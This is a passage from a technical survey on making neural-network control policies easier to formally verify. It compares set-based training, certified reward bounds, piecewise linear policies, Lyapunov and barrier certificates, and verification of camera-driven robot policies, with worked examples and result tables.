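| Verifier | Ordinary policy | Set-based policy |
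|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4 |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 |

Training used zonotopes, but the set-based policy was also easier to verify with tools that don't rely on them. The method therefore did more than adapt the policy to one tool's weaknesses. A smaller set of possible actions would make a policy easier to verify with any tool.

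Wendl and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. No verifier they knew of could bound its motion, so they tested it with random noise and attacks. The set-based policy's worst rewards were higher than those of the other policies, but this evidence comes from sampling rather than verification. Set-based training took 7.7 times as long as training with the ordinary algorithm.

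### Certified reward in a learned model

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, computed bounds for Hopper and three other simulated robots. Their method, CAROL, learns a model of the environment from the policy's experience and computes bounds for that model instead of the simulator. Abstract interpretation means calculating with sets of values instead of single values, and interval bound propagation (IBP) is one example.

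CAROL bounds the reward of a whole episode under sensor errors. In an example from the paper, the state starts at 1, the action equals the measured state, and each measurement can be off by up to 0.5. At each step, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum. Without errors, the total reward over two steps is (1 + 1) + (2 + 2) = 6. With errors, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second action between 1 and 3. The total reward is then between 4 and 8. The lower bound is exact, because measurements that are 0.5 too low at both steps give a reward of 4. Interval arithmetic loses no precision here because no terms cancel.

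The training loss is the difference between the ordinary reward and the guaranteed reward, here 6 − 4 = 2. The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep this loss below a chosen limit. Once the bounds are tight enough to meet the limit, the multiplier shrinks and training can put more weight on reward.

The resulting certificate is probabilistic, because the learned model may be wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the true reward under the worst sensor errors is, with high probability, at least the computed bound minus two corrections. One covers the limited number of sampled episodes. The other covers the model, and is proportional to

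1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

where δ is the probability that the model's error exceeds a stated limit at one step and T is the number of steps. With δ = 0.01, this factor is 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100. Long certificates therefore need a very reliable model.

CAROL also averages over random starting states and random motion, and considers the worst case only for sensor errors, so its certificate can guarantee a good average reward but can't rule out a collision from a particular start. On all four robots, Yang and colleagues report much higher certified rewards for CAROL than for two other robust methods, and similar rewards under actual attacks.

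### Policies that are linear in each region

Another way to get tight bounds is to restrict the form of the policy. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divide the state space into boxes and train a policy that is linear within each one. The network's first layer replaces the state with the limits of its box, so the rest of the network produces the same output everywhere in the box. That output is a list of coefficients for the action:

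a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

After training, a designer can evaluate the network once per box, record the coefficients and discard the network, so the verifier has no neurons to relax. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms still work, because the network has the same inputs and outputs as an ordinary policy. In four tasks, training took 6 to 30 per cent longer.

In an example with two state variables and four boxes, the rule is approximately

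a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂

when both variables are negative, and

a = −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂

when both are positive. The action can therefore jump at the border between two boxes. If the reachable set crosses a border, the verifier has to follow each part separately.

Tian and colleagues tested 26 combinations of task and network and verified all of their own piecewise linear policies. For ordinary networks trained to the same reward threshold, the verification tool POLAR succeeded in 20 cases. Verisig 2.0, which can't handle ReLU networks, succeeded in 9 of the 14 cases to which it applied. On one task, using networks with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, verification took 3 seconds for the piecewise linear policy. For the ordinary network, it took 157 seconds with POLAR and 1,443 with Verisig 2.0. The size of the piecewise linear network made almost no difference to verification time,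 because the verifier never analyses that network.

The largest task was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Computing the new policy's bounds for 15 steps took about 18 minutes, and the bounds were still close to the simulated trajectories at the end. The other two tools completed only two steps of the ordinary policy in two hours. But the new policy used only one box for this task, so it was linear. The result shows that a linear policy was good enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the method can handle many pieces in 12 dimensions. Cutting each variable's range in half would produce 4,096 boxes.

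Linear policies can still have loose bounds, as Chaudhury and colleagues' affine unicycle policy did. Tian and colleagues used Flow\*, a Taylor-model verifier that tracks how quantities depend on one another. The policies in their comparison also took different routes, so the difference in tightness doesn't come from the networks alone.

### The reward cost of a verifiable policy

A policy that is easy to verify may be worse at its task. The table shows the average reward over ten episodes for VSRL and for the highest-scoring baseline.

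| Task | Best baseline | VSRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 383 | 214 | −44% |
| Car, moving obstacles | 393 | 401 | +2% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 411 | 401 | −2% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 374 | 364 | −3% |
| 12-dimensional quadrotor | 145 | 122 | −16% |

In three tasks, VSRL gave up almost no reward. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, the best baseline failed in more than a tenth of the regions, so VSRL's lower reward came with some actual safety as well as a proof.

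Lane following shows the loss of reward in exchange for safety most clearly. Every baseline earned a total reward of at least 320 and was safe in 99.9 per cent of regions, and most were provably safe in over 98 per cent. VSRL removed the rare failures and proved the remaining regions safe, but lost a large part of the reward. The reward at each step is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance from the ideal state, with the car centred in its lane at the target speed. Over 500 steps, a total of 383 corresponds to a constant distance of 0.27, and 214 to a distance of 0.85.

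Driving too slowly would explain this. A car's sideways movement is proportional to its speed, so at a lower speed the same uncertainty about its heading produces less uncertainty about its position, and the bounds would stay inside the lane for longer. Wu and colleagues measured the reward but not the speed, so this is only a possible explanation.

Wendl and colleagues found that when they penalised only the action set, the vertical quadrotor flew more slowly and reached its goal later. This policy had the highest guaranteed reward when sensor errors were large, but ordinary training could do better when the errors were small or absent. A larger penalty strengthened the effect, and a very large one slowed training or prevented it from converging.

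A one-variable loop shows why this happens. Let the next state be x + u and the policy u = −k(x + e), where e is a sensor error of at most ε and k is between 0 and 1. The set of possible actions has width 2kε, so a penalty on this width favours a small k, which also makes the system slow. Without sensor errors, a state that starts at 1 falls to 0.03 after five steps for k = 0.5, but only to 0.59 for k = 0.1. In the long run, sensor errors can move the state by up to ε for any k above zero, so the slower policy is no more precise. The errors just take longer to build up, which can look like an improvement in a test that lasts a few seconds. Xie and Alanwar's theorem about slow memory variables describes the same loophole.

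Tian and colleagues' policies earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, and their rewards fell at a similar rate as noise increased. The training procedure partly ensures this, because it starts with one box and adds more only until the reward reaches a preset level. The resulting policy is as simple as the task allows. VSRL and set-based training instead change the policy to improve its bounds, and lose some reward as a result.

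These studies don't show which method gives the best proof for a given loss of reward. VSRL assumes perfect sensors and an uncertain starting state, set-based reinforcement learning adds sensor error at every step, and CAROL certifies an average reward instead of safety. Marzari and colleagues report that verification over many steps still has no standard benchmark and scalability remains its main limitation.

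## Stability and barrier certificates trained with bounds

Proofs that follow a system step by step get harder as the horizon grows. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a function of the state with a condition that covers only a single step. If the condition holds throughout a region, the system stays safe or stable forever.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V acts like a measure of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the system should come to rest, and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling towards zero, the system approaches the equilibrium.

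Let D be a box around the equilibrium. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues require every state x(t) in D with V(x(t)) < ρ to satisfy

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)), with x(t+1) also in D

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast V must fall, and ρ sets the size of the region. If the system starts in D with V below ρ, it is still in D one step later, with a smaller V, so the condition applies again. All such starting states therefore belong to the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

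For the 45° policy from the second section, V = x₁² + x₂² is a valid certificate. Each step multiplies V by 0.8², or 0.64. V is at most 2 in the initial box, and a coordinate can exceed the safety limit of 2 only if V exceeds 4, so the policy is safe at every horizon. The redrawn boxes could prove safety for only five steps.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function B separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Suppose the state changes continuously at the rate F(x). Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

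- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state
- ∇B(x) · F(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The Lie derivative ∇B · F is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross the surface B = 0 from below, but B is falling everywhere on that surface.

For example, let x change at the rate −x from a start between −1 and 1, and let states with |x| ≥ 2 be unsafe. Then B = x² − 2 is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe states. Where B = 0, B changes at the rate −2x² = −4. This proves that the system is safe, but a barrier function doesn't prove that the system converges.

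### Why loose bounds still matter

A certificate removes the looseness that builds up over many steps, but the verifier still has to prove the one-step condition for every state in a region. For a Lyapunov function V, this is hardest near the equilibrium, because V and its decrease both shrink to zero there.

The 45° policy shows how quickly the work grows. Suppose interval arithmetic bounds V separately before and after the step, over a small box of half-width r centred at (d, 0). V is at least (d − r)² before the step and at most 0.64(d + 2r)² after it. The proof needs the upper bound after the step to be smaller than the lower bound before it, which requires r < d/13. The boxes must therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from the equilibrium. A box that contains the equilibrium always fails, because its lowest V is zero.

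A square of half-width d divides into 169 boxes of half-width d/13. With six state variables instead of two, the same division gives 13⁶ boxes, or about 4.8 million.

Li and colleagues describe two ways to deal with the equilibrium. In continuous time, they leave out a small neighbourhood around it and prove that every trajectory enters that neighbourhood. In a discrete-time example, they set κ to 0.1 and allow the inequality to fail by up to 10⁻⁶. This tolerance weakens the result slightly, since it guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵.

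The region where V < ρ is usually not a box, but the verifier accepts only boxes as input. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state x in D either has V(x) ≥ ρ or satisfies the inequality. Requiring V to fall everywhere in D would be simpler, but that condition often fails even when a valid certificate exists.

Lost dependence also loosens bounds here. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, train a controller together with a certificate that its trajectories converge towards one another. They report that bounding the usual matrix inequality directly is needlessly conservative because it handles dependencies poorly, so they bound a different matrix function and check 2ⁿ corners of the result.

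### Training on counterexamples or on bounds

A designer usually trains the certificate as a neural network or a quadratic function, often together with the policy. In the common method, counterexample-guided training, a checker searches for states that violate the condition and the optimiser changes the weights to remove the violations. These two steps repeat until the search finds no violations, and a verifier then attempts the proof.

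Like adversarial training, the counterexample method corrects individual inputs but does not push the optimiser to tighten the bounds between them. Li and colleagues add that it typically needs a specially designed starting point.

Certified training minimises the verifier's bound on the violation instead. But a certificate must hold throughout D, and a single bound over a box that large is far too loose to be useful. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* by Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) put branch-and-bound inside the training loop for barrier functions, and Shi and colleagues did the same for Lyapunov functions.

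### The fivefold speed-up

A 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that certified training can produce a quadrotor model that is 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The tutorial cites no source for this claim, but the figure matches *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), in which verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 11.5 minutes. The later version, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger gains.

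The method trains the policy and V together. It begins by cutting D into boxes, 46,336 of them for the quadrotor, and then repeats these steps:

1. Use CROWN, with IBP for the hidden layers, to compute an upper bound on the violation in each box. The violation is the amount by which V fails to fall enough, plus the distance by which the next state leaves D. States with V ≥ ρ don't count.
2. Update the weights to reduce the average positive bound. A much smaller term in the loss penalises the worst violation that a gradient attack finds in each box.
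3. Split every unproved box in two, along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss.

The optimiser could meet the condition trivially by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states to check. A further loss term prevents this by penalising large values of V whenever too few states sampled at random from D have V < ρ.

Training for the quadrotor ended with 29 million boxes, 95.6 per cent of which needed no more splitting. α,β-CROWN then completed the proof. It can start again from the whole of D or continue from the boxes left over from training.

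The table compares this method with the best earlier one, which trained on counterexamples. "Region" is the volume of the certified region of attraction. In the last row, the policy receives only four distance readings, so the verifier must also cover errors in four estimated state variables.

| System | Variables | Counterexamples: region | Counterexamples: time | Bounds: region | Bounds: time from D | Bounds: time from training boxes |
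|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 10.5 | 34 s | 14.0 | 17.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 144 s | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, distance readings | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | over 12 h | 0.8 h |

Verification of the six-variable quadrotor is now about 27 times as fast when it starts from D and 80 times as fast when it starts from the training boxes. The 27-fold figure better measures how much easier the model is to verify, because the 80-fold figure also includes the gain from splitting done during training. In the eight-variable case, verification from D did not finish in 12 hours, although the region was 164 times as large as the earlier one.

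The gains in width are much smaller than these gains in volume. A region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is on average 1.6 times as wide, and one with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is 1.9 times as wide.

Both methods used the same network designs, so the training explains the difference. The training could have tightened the bounds or made V fall by a larger margin, but Shi and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately.

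Training with bounds also shifted some of the computing time from verification to training. For the six-variable quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours with bounds and 8 minutes with counterexamples, so the total time for training and verification rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the eight-variable quadrotor, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

The 2024 version set κ to 0 for the quadrotor. The inequality then requires only that V never increase, which keeps the state inside the region but doesn't by itself prove convergence.

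That version also tested simpler ways of splitting. CROWN verified 99.95 per cent of the boxes in a fixed grid of 65 million, but mostly because V was at least ρ there. It verified only 38 per cent of the boxes that could contain states with V < ρ, and the candidate region had shrunk to a volume of 0.08. Always splitting the longest side left a candidate region with a volume of 0.0095. The final verification failed in both cases.

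Shi and colleagues found that their method split most heavily where at least one state variable was close to its equilibrium value. This fits the hand calculation, in which boxes near the equilibrium must be smaller.

### Barrier certificates that need no separate verifier

Kranzlmüller and colleagues turn the three barrier conditions into a loss that is zero only if all of them hold. They use zonotopes to bound B over the unsafe states and over the initial states, and penalise any bound on the wrong side of zero. To check the Lie derivative, they need to know where B = 0, and this surface moves with every update. They therefore split the state space again in each iteration, discard the parts where B provably has no zero, and bound the Lie derivative on the rest.

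Because every bound is sound, a loss of zero is itself a proof, and the finished network needs no further check.

The tests covered 13 systems with two to nine state variables, each with ten random initialisations. All 130 training runs produced a valid certificate, in an average of 0.5 to 19 seconds per system. The comparison included two tools that alternate between training and verification, FOSSIL and SynNBC:

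| | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems solved at least once | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Average training-verification cycles | none; one training run | 1 to 17.4 | 1 to 6.3 |
| Time on an eight-variable linear system | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 25.6 s |
| Success rate on that system | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The 6.3 for SynNBC may be a misprint, since it matches the tool's running time in seconds on the same system. The counts are also hard to compare, because set-based training took between 16 and 3,187 epochs on average, while one FOSSIL cycle can include up to 1,000 epochs.

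Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems, but on a two-variable system with exponential dynamics, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds.

Loose bounds could still prevent success. On a three-variable polynomial system, one network design failed in all ten runs when the method split the state space in one round, and succeeded in all ten with two rounds, because the finer pieces enclosed the surface B = 0 more closely. The bound on the Lie derivative also ignores some of the dependence between the gradient of B and the system's velocity, because the method bounds them separately before multiplying them.

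None of these systems has a policy to train, so the results show only that training can make a certificate easy to prove when the dynamics are fixed. They don't show whether this also works when a policy and certificate are trained together.

### When the safe set collapses

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), studies certificates that judge actions as well as states. A Q-network gives each state x and action u a score Q(x, u), and a filter blocks any action whose score is above zero. The filter keeps the system safe if two conditions hold whenever Q(x, u) ≤ 0:

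- The state x meets the safety constraint.
- After action u, some next action also has a score of zero or less.

If Q is positive everywhere, both conditions hold trivially because the filter allows no action. Fine-tuning on counterexamples pushes the network in this direction, since it raises the score of each state and action that violates a condition.

The table gives the size of the safe set (the state-action pairs with a score of zero or less) after fine-tuning and after the final verification. The plain network is fully connected.

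| Task | Plain: fine-tuned | Plain: verified | Multiplicative: fine-tuned | Multiplicative: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| Double integrator in two dimensions | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

The plain network's safe set was empty on two tasks after fine-tuning and on all four after verification. The search during fine-tuning used an optimistic bound on the best next score, so every violation it found was real, and false alarms can't explain the losses at that stage.

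The multiplicative network has one branch for the state and another for the state and action together. Each produces eight numbers, and Q is the sum of their pairwise products. This suits the problem because an action's effect on safety depends on the state. For example, steering left is safe with an obstacle on the right but dangerous with one on the left. Over a short time step, the action's effect on Q is approximately the action multiplied by a factor that depends on the state. Li, Hu and colleagues argue that a fully connected network has difficulty representing such a product.

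Their final check is stricter than the condition requires. It tests only the next action that a separate policy network chooses, so it can reject a pair even when another action would be safe. This may explain part of the drop between fine-tuning and verification.

Both networks learned from counterexamples, so the difference between them came from their design. Shi and colleagues instead added a loss term to keep their region from collapsing.

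### Missing certificates and small regions

A search for a certificate can fail even if the policy is safe, because the chosen family of functions may not contain a valid certificate. For the 45° policy, V = x₁² + x₂² is valid, but V = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) is not, because it rises by 13 per cent in one step from the corner (1, 1). The redrawn boxes grew by the same factor because the regions where this second V is below a given value are upright squares.

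Kranzlmüller and colleagues saw the same problem in training. A network with a single linear layer was fast and reliable on a four-variable linear system but failed to certify the two-variable exponential system within 10,000 epochs, so the shape of the dynamics mattered more than the number of variables. Deeper networks succeeded, but they needed more computation and tighter enclosures of the surface B = 0.

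When the search succeeds, the certified region may still be too small to include every possible starting state. With Shi and colleagues' method, it fills 88 per cent of D for the pendulum with large torque, 8 per cent for a four-variable cart and pole, 1 per cent for the six-variable quadrotor, and about 0.1 per cent for the quadrotor with distance readings. These policies have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. The method splits D along the state variables, which becomes impractical as their number grows. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the states of neurons during training instead.

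## Trials on robots and camera-driven policies

The certificates in the previous section relied on known equations of motion, and most of the policies took the state directly as input. For a robot that pushes objects or steers by camera, often neither the equations nor the state is available. Designers then replace the missing equations with a network trained on data, so any proof applies to that network rather than to the robot.

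### Taylor models joined to CROWN

Shen and Chou built a verifier fast enough to run during both training and planning. It writes each set of states as a linear Taylor model:

state = c + Az + an error interval

Here c is the centre, and z holds the initial uncertainties, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the time. The matrix A records how the state depends on them. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN typically turned this expression into a box before bounding the policy, which discards A. Shen and Chou pass the whole expression into the network and make CROWN use the same slope for its lower and upper linear bounds. These parallel bounds can be written as one line plus an interval, so the action is again a linear Taylor model in the same z.

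For example, let the next state be x − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is the action and x is between −1 and 1. The true range is −1 to 0. A verifier that boxes the action first gets −2 to 1. With parallel lines, ReLU(x) is within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.25, so the next state lies between −1 and 0.5. Ordinary CROWN would give the exact range here, because its lower line can have a slope of 1. The shared slope makes the bounds looser, but it lets the verifier carry the result into the next step without boxing it.

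The tool works this way for continuous-time systems. It bounds the controller's action, holds that action constant for one control interval, and follows the dynamics through smaller steps. The discrete-time version, which the planner uses, does draw a new box after every step, so wrapping can still occur. On an untrained network with three layers of 96 neurons, it produced slightly looser sets over ten steps than CROWN applied to all ten steps together, but it ran about 100 times as fast.

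### Tightness on larger systems

That speed leaves time for refinement. In one test, the basic calculation took 2 milliseconds and gave a set with a volume of 91.94. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume to 27.56 and took only 2.3 times as long, because a graphics processor bounds the pieces in parallel. Twenty steps of gradient refinement reduced it to 18.18 but took 108 milliseconds. Splitting doesn't change the true set, so the entire reduction comes from a tighter bound. In the planner, gradient refinement adjusts the robot's actions, which can also shrink the true set.

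The largest test was a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the computed ranges of position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated trajectories. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. The simulated trajectories miss the extremes of a 72-dimensional set, so the true excess is probably smaller. But widths multiply to give volume, so if all 18 position ranges were 1.37 times too wide, their combined volume would be nearly 300 times too large.

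A simulated arm with ten joints was harder to bound tightly. After one second, the computed range of its tip was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44. The initial uncertainty was in the ten joint velocities, and halving the range of each one once would take 1,024 pieces.

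### Training with smaller certified sets

Shen and Chou trained networks for two tasks. In the first, a cylindrical pusher slides a T-shaped block across a surface. The state consists of five numbers, which give the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. The training data come from a physics simulator. The second task is to fly a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its controller, a network with two layers of 64 neurons, turns a desired velocity into thrust and torques. A separate learned model, used for planning, tracks only the three position variables.

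The loss adds log(1 + summed widths), one of the penalties compared earlier, to the usual prediction or tracking error. Training also follows the schedule described there, which lengthens the horizon and shrinks the initial set.

Training with the penalty produced three dynamics models and two controllers across the two tasks. On 1,000 random initial sets, these networks performed almost as well as those trained without the penalty. Their certified sets were much smaller and closer to the extent of simulated trajectories. Shen and Chou show the difference in set size in plots but don't give an average ratio.

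A smaller set can mean that a controller has made the robot steadier, but it can't mean this for a dynamics model, which has no effect on the robot. Suppose a real system leaves its state unchanged and the model shrinks it by 1 per cent per step. The one-step error is tiny, but after 20 steps the model's set is 18 per cent too narrow. A penalty on width encourages this error, while the prediction loss discourages it. Comparing the certified sets with trajectories of the true dynamics, as Shen and Chou did, can also reveal a set that is too small.

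They then extended the quadrotor's horizon to five times its original length. The table gives the median ratio of computed to sampled volume (the inverse of tightness), where a ratio of 1 is exact.

| Horizon | Planning model | Controller | Controller, 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.24 |

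The medians leave out trajectories whose bounds became infinite. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw in half, which gives the eight pieces, reduced the share of such trajectories from 42 to 24 per cent. The last column therefore includes hard cases that the unsplit column omits, which probably explains why splitting seems to loosen the bounds at twice the original horizon.

### Planning in simulation and on a robot arm

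The planner adds the hinge penalty on computed sets, described earlier, to each candidate plan's score. The penalty is soft, so the best-scoring plan can still break a safety requirement.

In simulation, Shen and Chou compared this planner with one that ignores the bounds. All versions succeeded about equally often with small or no disturbances. With large disturbances, the success rate of ordinary planning with ordinary models fell sharply, especially on the quadrotor, while bound-aware planning with the penalised models did consistently better. In one failure, the ordinary planner put the pusher so close to the block that they touched by accident, and the robot could not recover.

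In the only hardware demonstration, a Kuka iiwa arm pushed a real T-shaped block. The planner ran about ten times a second, or five with gradient refinement. This shows that a robot can compute outer bounds while it works, but Shen and Chou call the evaluation qualitative and report no success rate or comparison on hardware. The quadrotor flew only in simulation.

### What a proof about a learned model covers

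Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. To extend such a proof to the robot, a designer needs a limit on the model's error. Suppose the model is never wrong by more than 1 mm in one step, and each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. After T steps, the robot can be outside the computed set by up to

1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1) millimetres

For 20 steps, this is 8.8 mm if L = 0.9 and 57 mm if L = 1.1. A model whose trajectories converge therefore needs a much smaller allowance, provided the robot's trajectories also converge.

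Any fixed error limit is hard to justify for pushing, because a pusher that is a millimetre too far to one side may miss the block altogether, and a smooth network will tend to blur this sudden change. Shen and Chou list contact and long horizons as open problems, and suggest enlarging the sets by a statistically calibrated allowance for model error.

The planner and the low-level controller also use different models. A plan that is safe for the three-variable position model is safe for the full quadrotor only if the controller keeps its tracking error within the uncertainty the planner assumes.

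### A learned model of the camera

Policies that read camera images pose a further problem because no formula gives the image a robot will see from each state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network to generate the image from the state. They then bound this network, the policy and the dynamics in a closed loop.

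Earlier image generators took a random input to vary their pictures, and a verifier has to cover every value of that input. Geng and colleagues' network has no random input. The range computed for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with this network than with a generator that had one, depending on the task.

The images were greyscale and only 96 pixels square, and the policies had two small convolutional layers and 64 neurons in their largest dense layer. Even so, after 20 steps of the loop and with a limit of 400 or 800 seconds, the share of the initial set left undecided was 1 per cent for a car climbing a hill, 4 per cent for a pendulum, 8 per cent for a pole balanced on a cart and 56 per cent for a braking car. IBP decided none of the initial set for the pendulum or the cart.

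The image-drawing network and the policy together caused an average of 67 to 78 per cent of the bounds' excess width, depending on the task, and the dynamics caused the rest. For the largest initial boxes, the share from the network and policy rose to between 83 and 96 per cent. Geng and colleagues trained these policies for reward alone, so the results don't show how much a bound-size penalty would help.

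The verdicts apply only to the loop that uses the drawn images. In simulated runs, trajectories in this loop differed from those with the original camera images by less than 1 per cent of the state range on three tasks, and by 4.5 per cent for the braking car. These are averages from 20 starting states per task, so the worst difference could be larger.

### Set-based training behind a fixed interface

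Many recent robot policies generate actions by denoising. They start from random numbers and pass them through a large network, often repeatedly, until the numbers form a sequence of actions. When a verifier passes a set of possible inputs through the network, each layer adds relaxation error. If every layer made the set just 5 per cent too wide, ten passes through a 20-layer network would make it about 17,000 times too wide. The image encoder in front of the policy adds relaxation error in the same way.

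Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, pass sets only through the policy's final network, not through its image encoder. Two cameras feed the encoder, a standard ResNet18 with fixed weights. It produces 1,024 numbers, which a linear map compresses to 32. The final network, a smaller ReLU network, combines these 32 numbers with the robot's joint readings and the task description, and outputs seven action values for each of the next ten time steps.

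It updates its internal state x once, to x + v(x), where v is a learned function. Zonotopes record that both terms depend on the same x.

The uncertainty comes from one camera, which may have turned by up to 1 degree about each axis and moved by up to 1 mm along each. Huang and colleagues applied such shifts to images from 180 states and measured how far the interface numbers moved. In 95 per cent of cases, no number moved by more than 0.240. Training therefore passes a box with this half-width in all 32 dimensions through the policy, using the zonotope method described earlier for reinforcement learning. The loss is

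imitation error + λ max(0, width − target)

where the width is the largest half-range of any action value, divided by the size of the whole action and averaged over the training batch. This is a hinge penalty, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training.

### How much of the gain is tightness

The main experiment uses a simulated arm that puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer. Huang and colleagues compared four training methods that started from the same network and used the same data. Consistency training teaches the network to produce similar actions for the original and shifted images, and adversarial training penalises the largest change in action that an attack finds inside the interface box. The table gives medians from three training runs per method.

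| Training | Computed half-width | Largest deviation found by attack | Width divided by attack | Calibrated radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 650 | 0.62 | 933 | 0.191 |
| Consistency | 653 | 0.64 | 935 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | 483 | 0.40 | 1,224 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 2.5 | 0.16 | 16 | 0.111 |

The attack estimates the true range, so a smaller reaction can be distinguished from a tighter bound. Compared with imitation alone, set-based training cut the largest deviation the attack found by a factor of about 4 and the looseness of the bound by a factor of nearly 60, so most of the reduction in width came from the tighter bound. Adversarial training also reduced the deviation but, as with image classifiers, left the bound at least as loose.

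A bound 16 times too wide is still loose compared with the bounds for the small control problems in earlier sections. The attack may have missed the largest deviation, so the true factor could be lower.

The set-based policies could still do the task, succeeding on new starting arrangements in 86 to 88 per cent of trials with the original camera and 92 to 98 per cent with a shifted one. Results were less consistent across ten tasks, with one training run per method on each. Huang and colleagues required a success rate of at least 85 per cent both with and without camera shifts. Set-based policies met this standard on three tasks and policies trained only with varied images met it on one, while neither method did on the other seven.

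Some of the largest reductions in the radius came with worse performance. For putting soup and cheese in a basket, the radius fell by a factor of 5, but success with the original camera fell from 78 to 48 per cent. On the drawer task, where both methods met the standard, the set-based method had a slightly larger radius in this comparison.

### A statistical guarantee

The last column of the table gives the calibrated radius, a limit on how far a camera shift changes the commanded action. Huang and colleagues calculate it from samples, without using the computed set:

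1. Take 200 random starting arrangements of the scene and draw one random camera shift for each.
2. For each arrangement, record the largest change in any continuous action value over 16 stored states.
3. Sort the 200 results. For a 99 per cent guarantee, the radius is the 199th smallest.

This method is called split conformal prediction. If a new arrangement and shift come from the same distribution, the new result is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, so it has a probability of at least 199/201, or 99 per cent, of being no larger than the 199th. In a check on 100 further arrangements, the radius held in 99 to 100 per cent of cases.

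The calculation works for policies of any size because it does not use the network's internals. Set-based training improved the radius, but the guarantee does not depend on a verifier.

A worst-case guarantee would cover every permitted shift, but one result in a hundred can exceed the calibrated radius, by any amount. The radius is also calibrated on the assumption that shifts are spread evenly over the permitted range, so rare combinations have little effect on it. The chance that a random shift is above 90 per cent of its limit in all six coordinates is one in a million, but a badly mounted camera could stay in such a position for months.

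The radius also applies only to single decisions. It is calculated by comparing the actions chosen in stored states, without accounting for how a changed action alters the next state, so it cannot rule out a collision later in the movement.

The interface box doesn't give a worst-case guarantee either. Depending on the run, it contained the shifts at all 16 states for 76 to 100 per cent of the test arrangements, because its limit of 0.240 covers 95 per cent of individual states. If the states were independent, all 16 shifts would fall within the limit 44 per cent of the time.

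Huang and colleagues also computed a bound that holds for every sampled shift by passing boxes just large enough to contain each shift through the policy. Calibrated at the same 99 per cent level, this bound had a median of 1.9 for the set-based policies and about 950 for those trained by imitation alone. It is still much larger than the directly calibrated radius and still depends on which shifts are sampled.

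### Whether the interface solves the problem

The small interface makes training possible. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty at the 1,024 numbers instead of the 32, the computed widths reached their targets, but the best policy succeeded in only half of its trials, and with tighter targets no trial succeeded.

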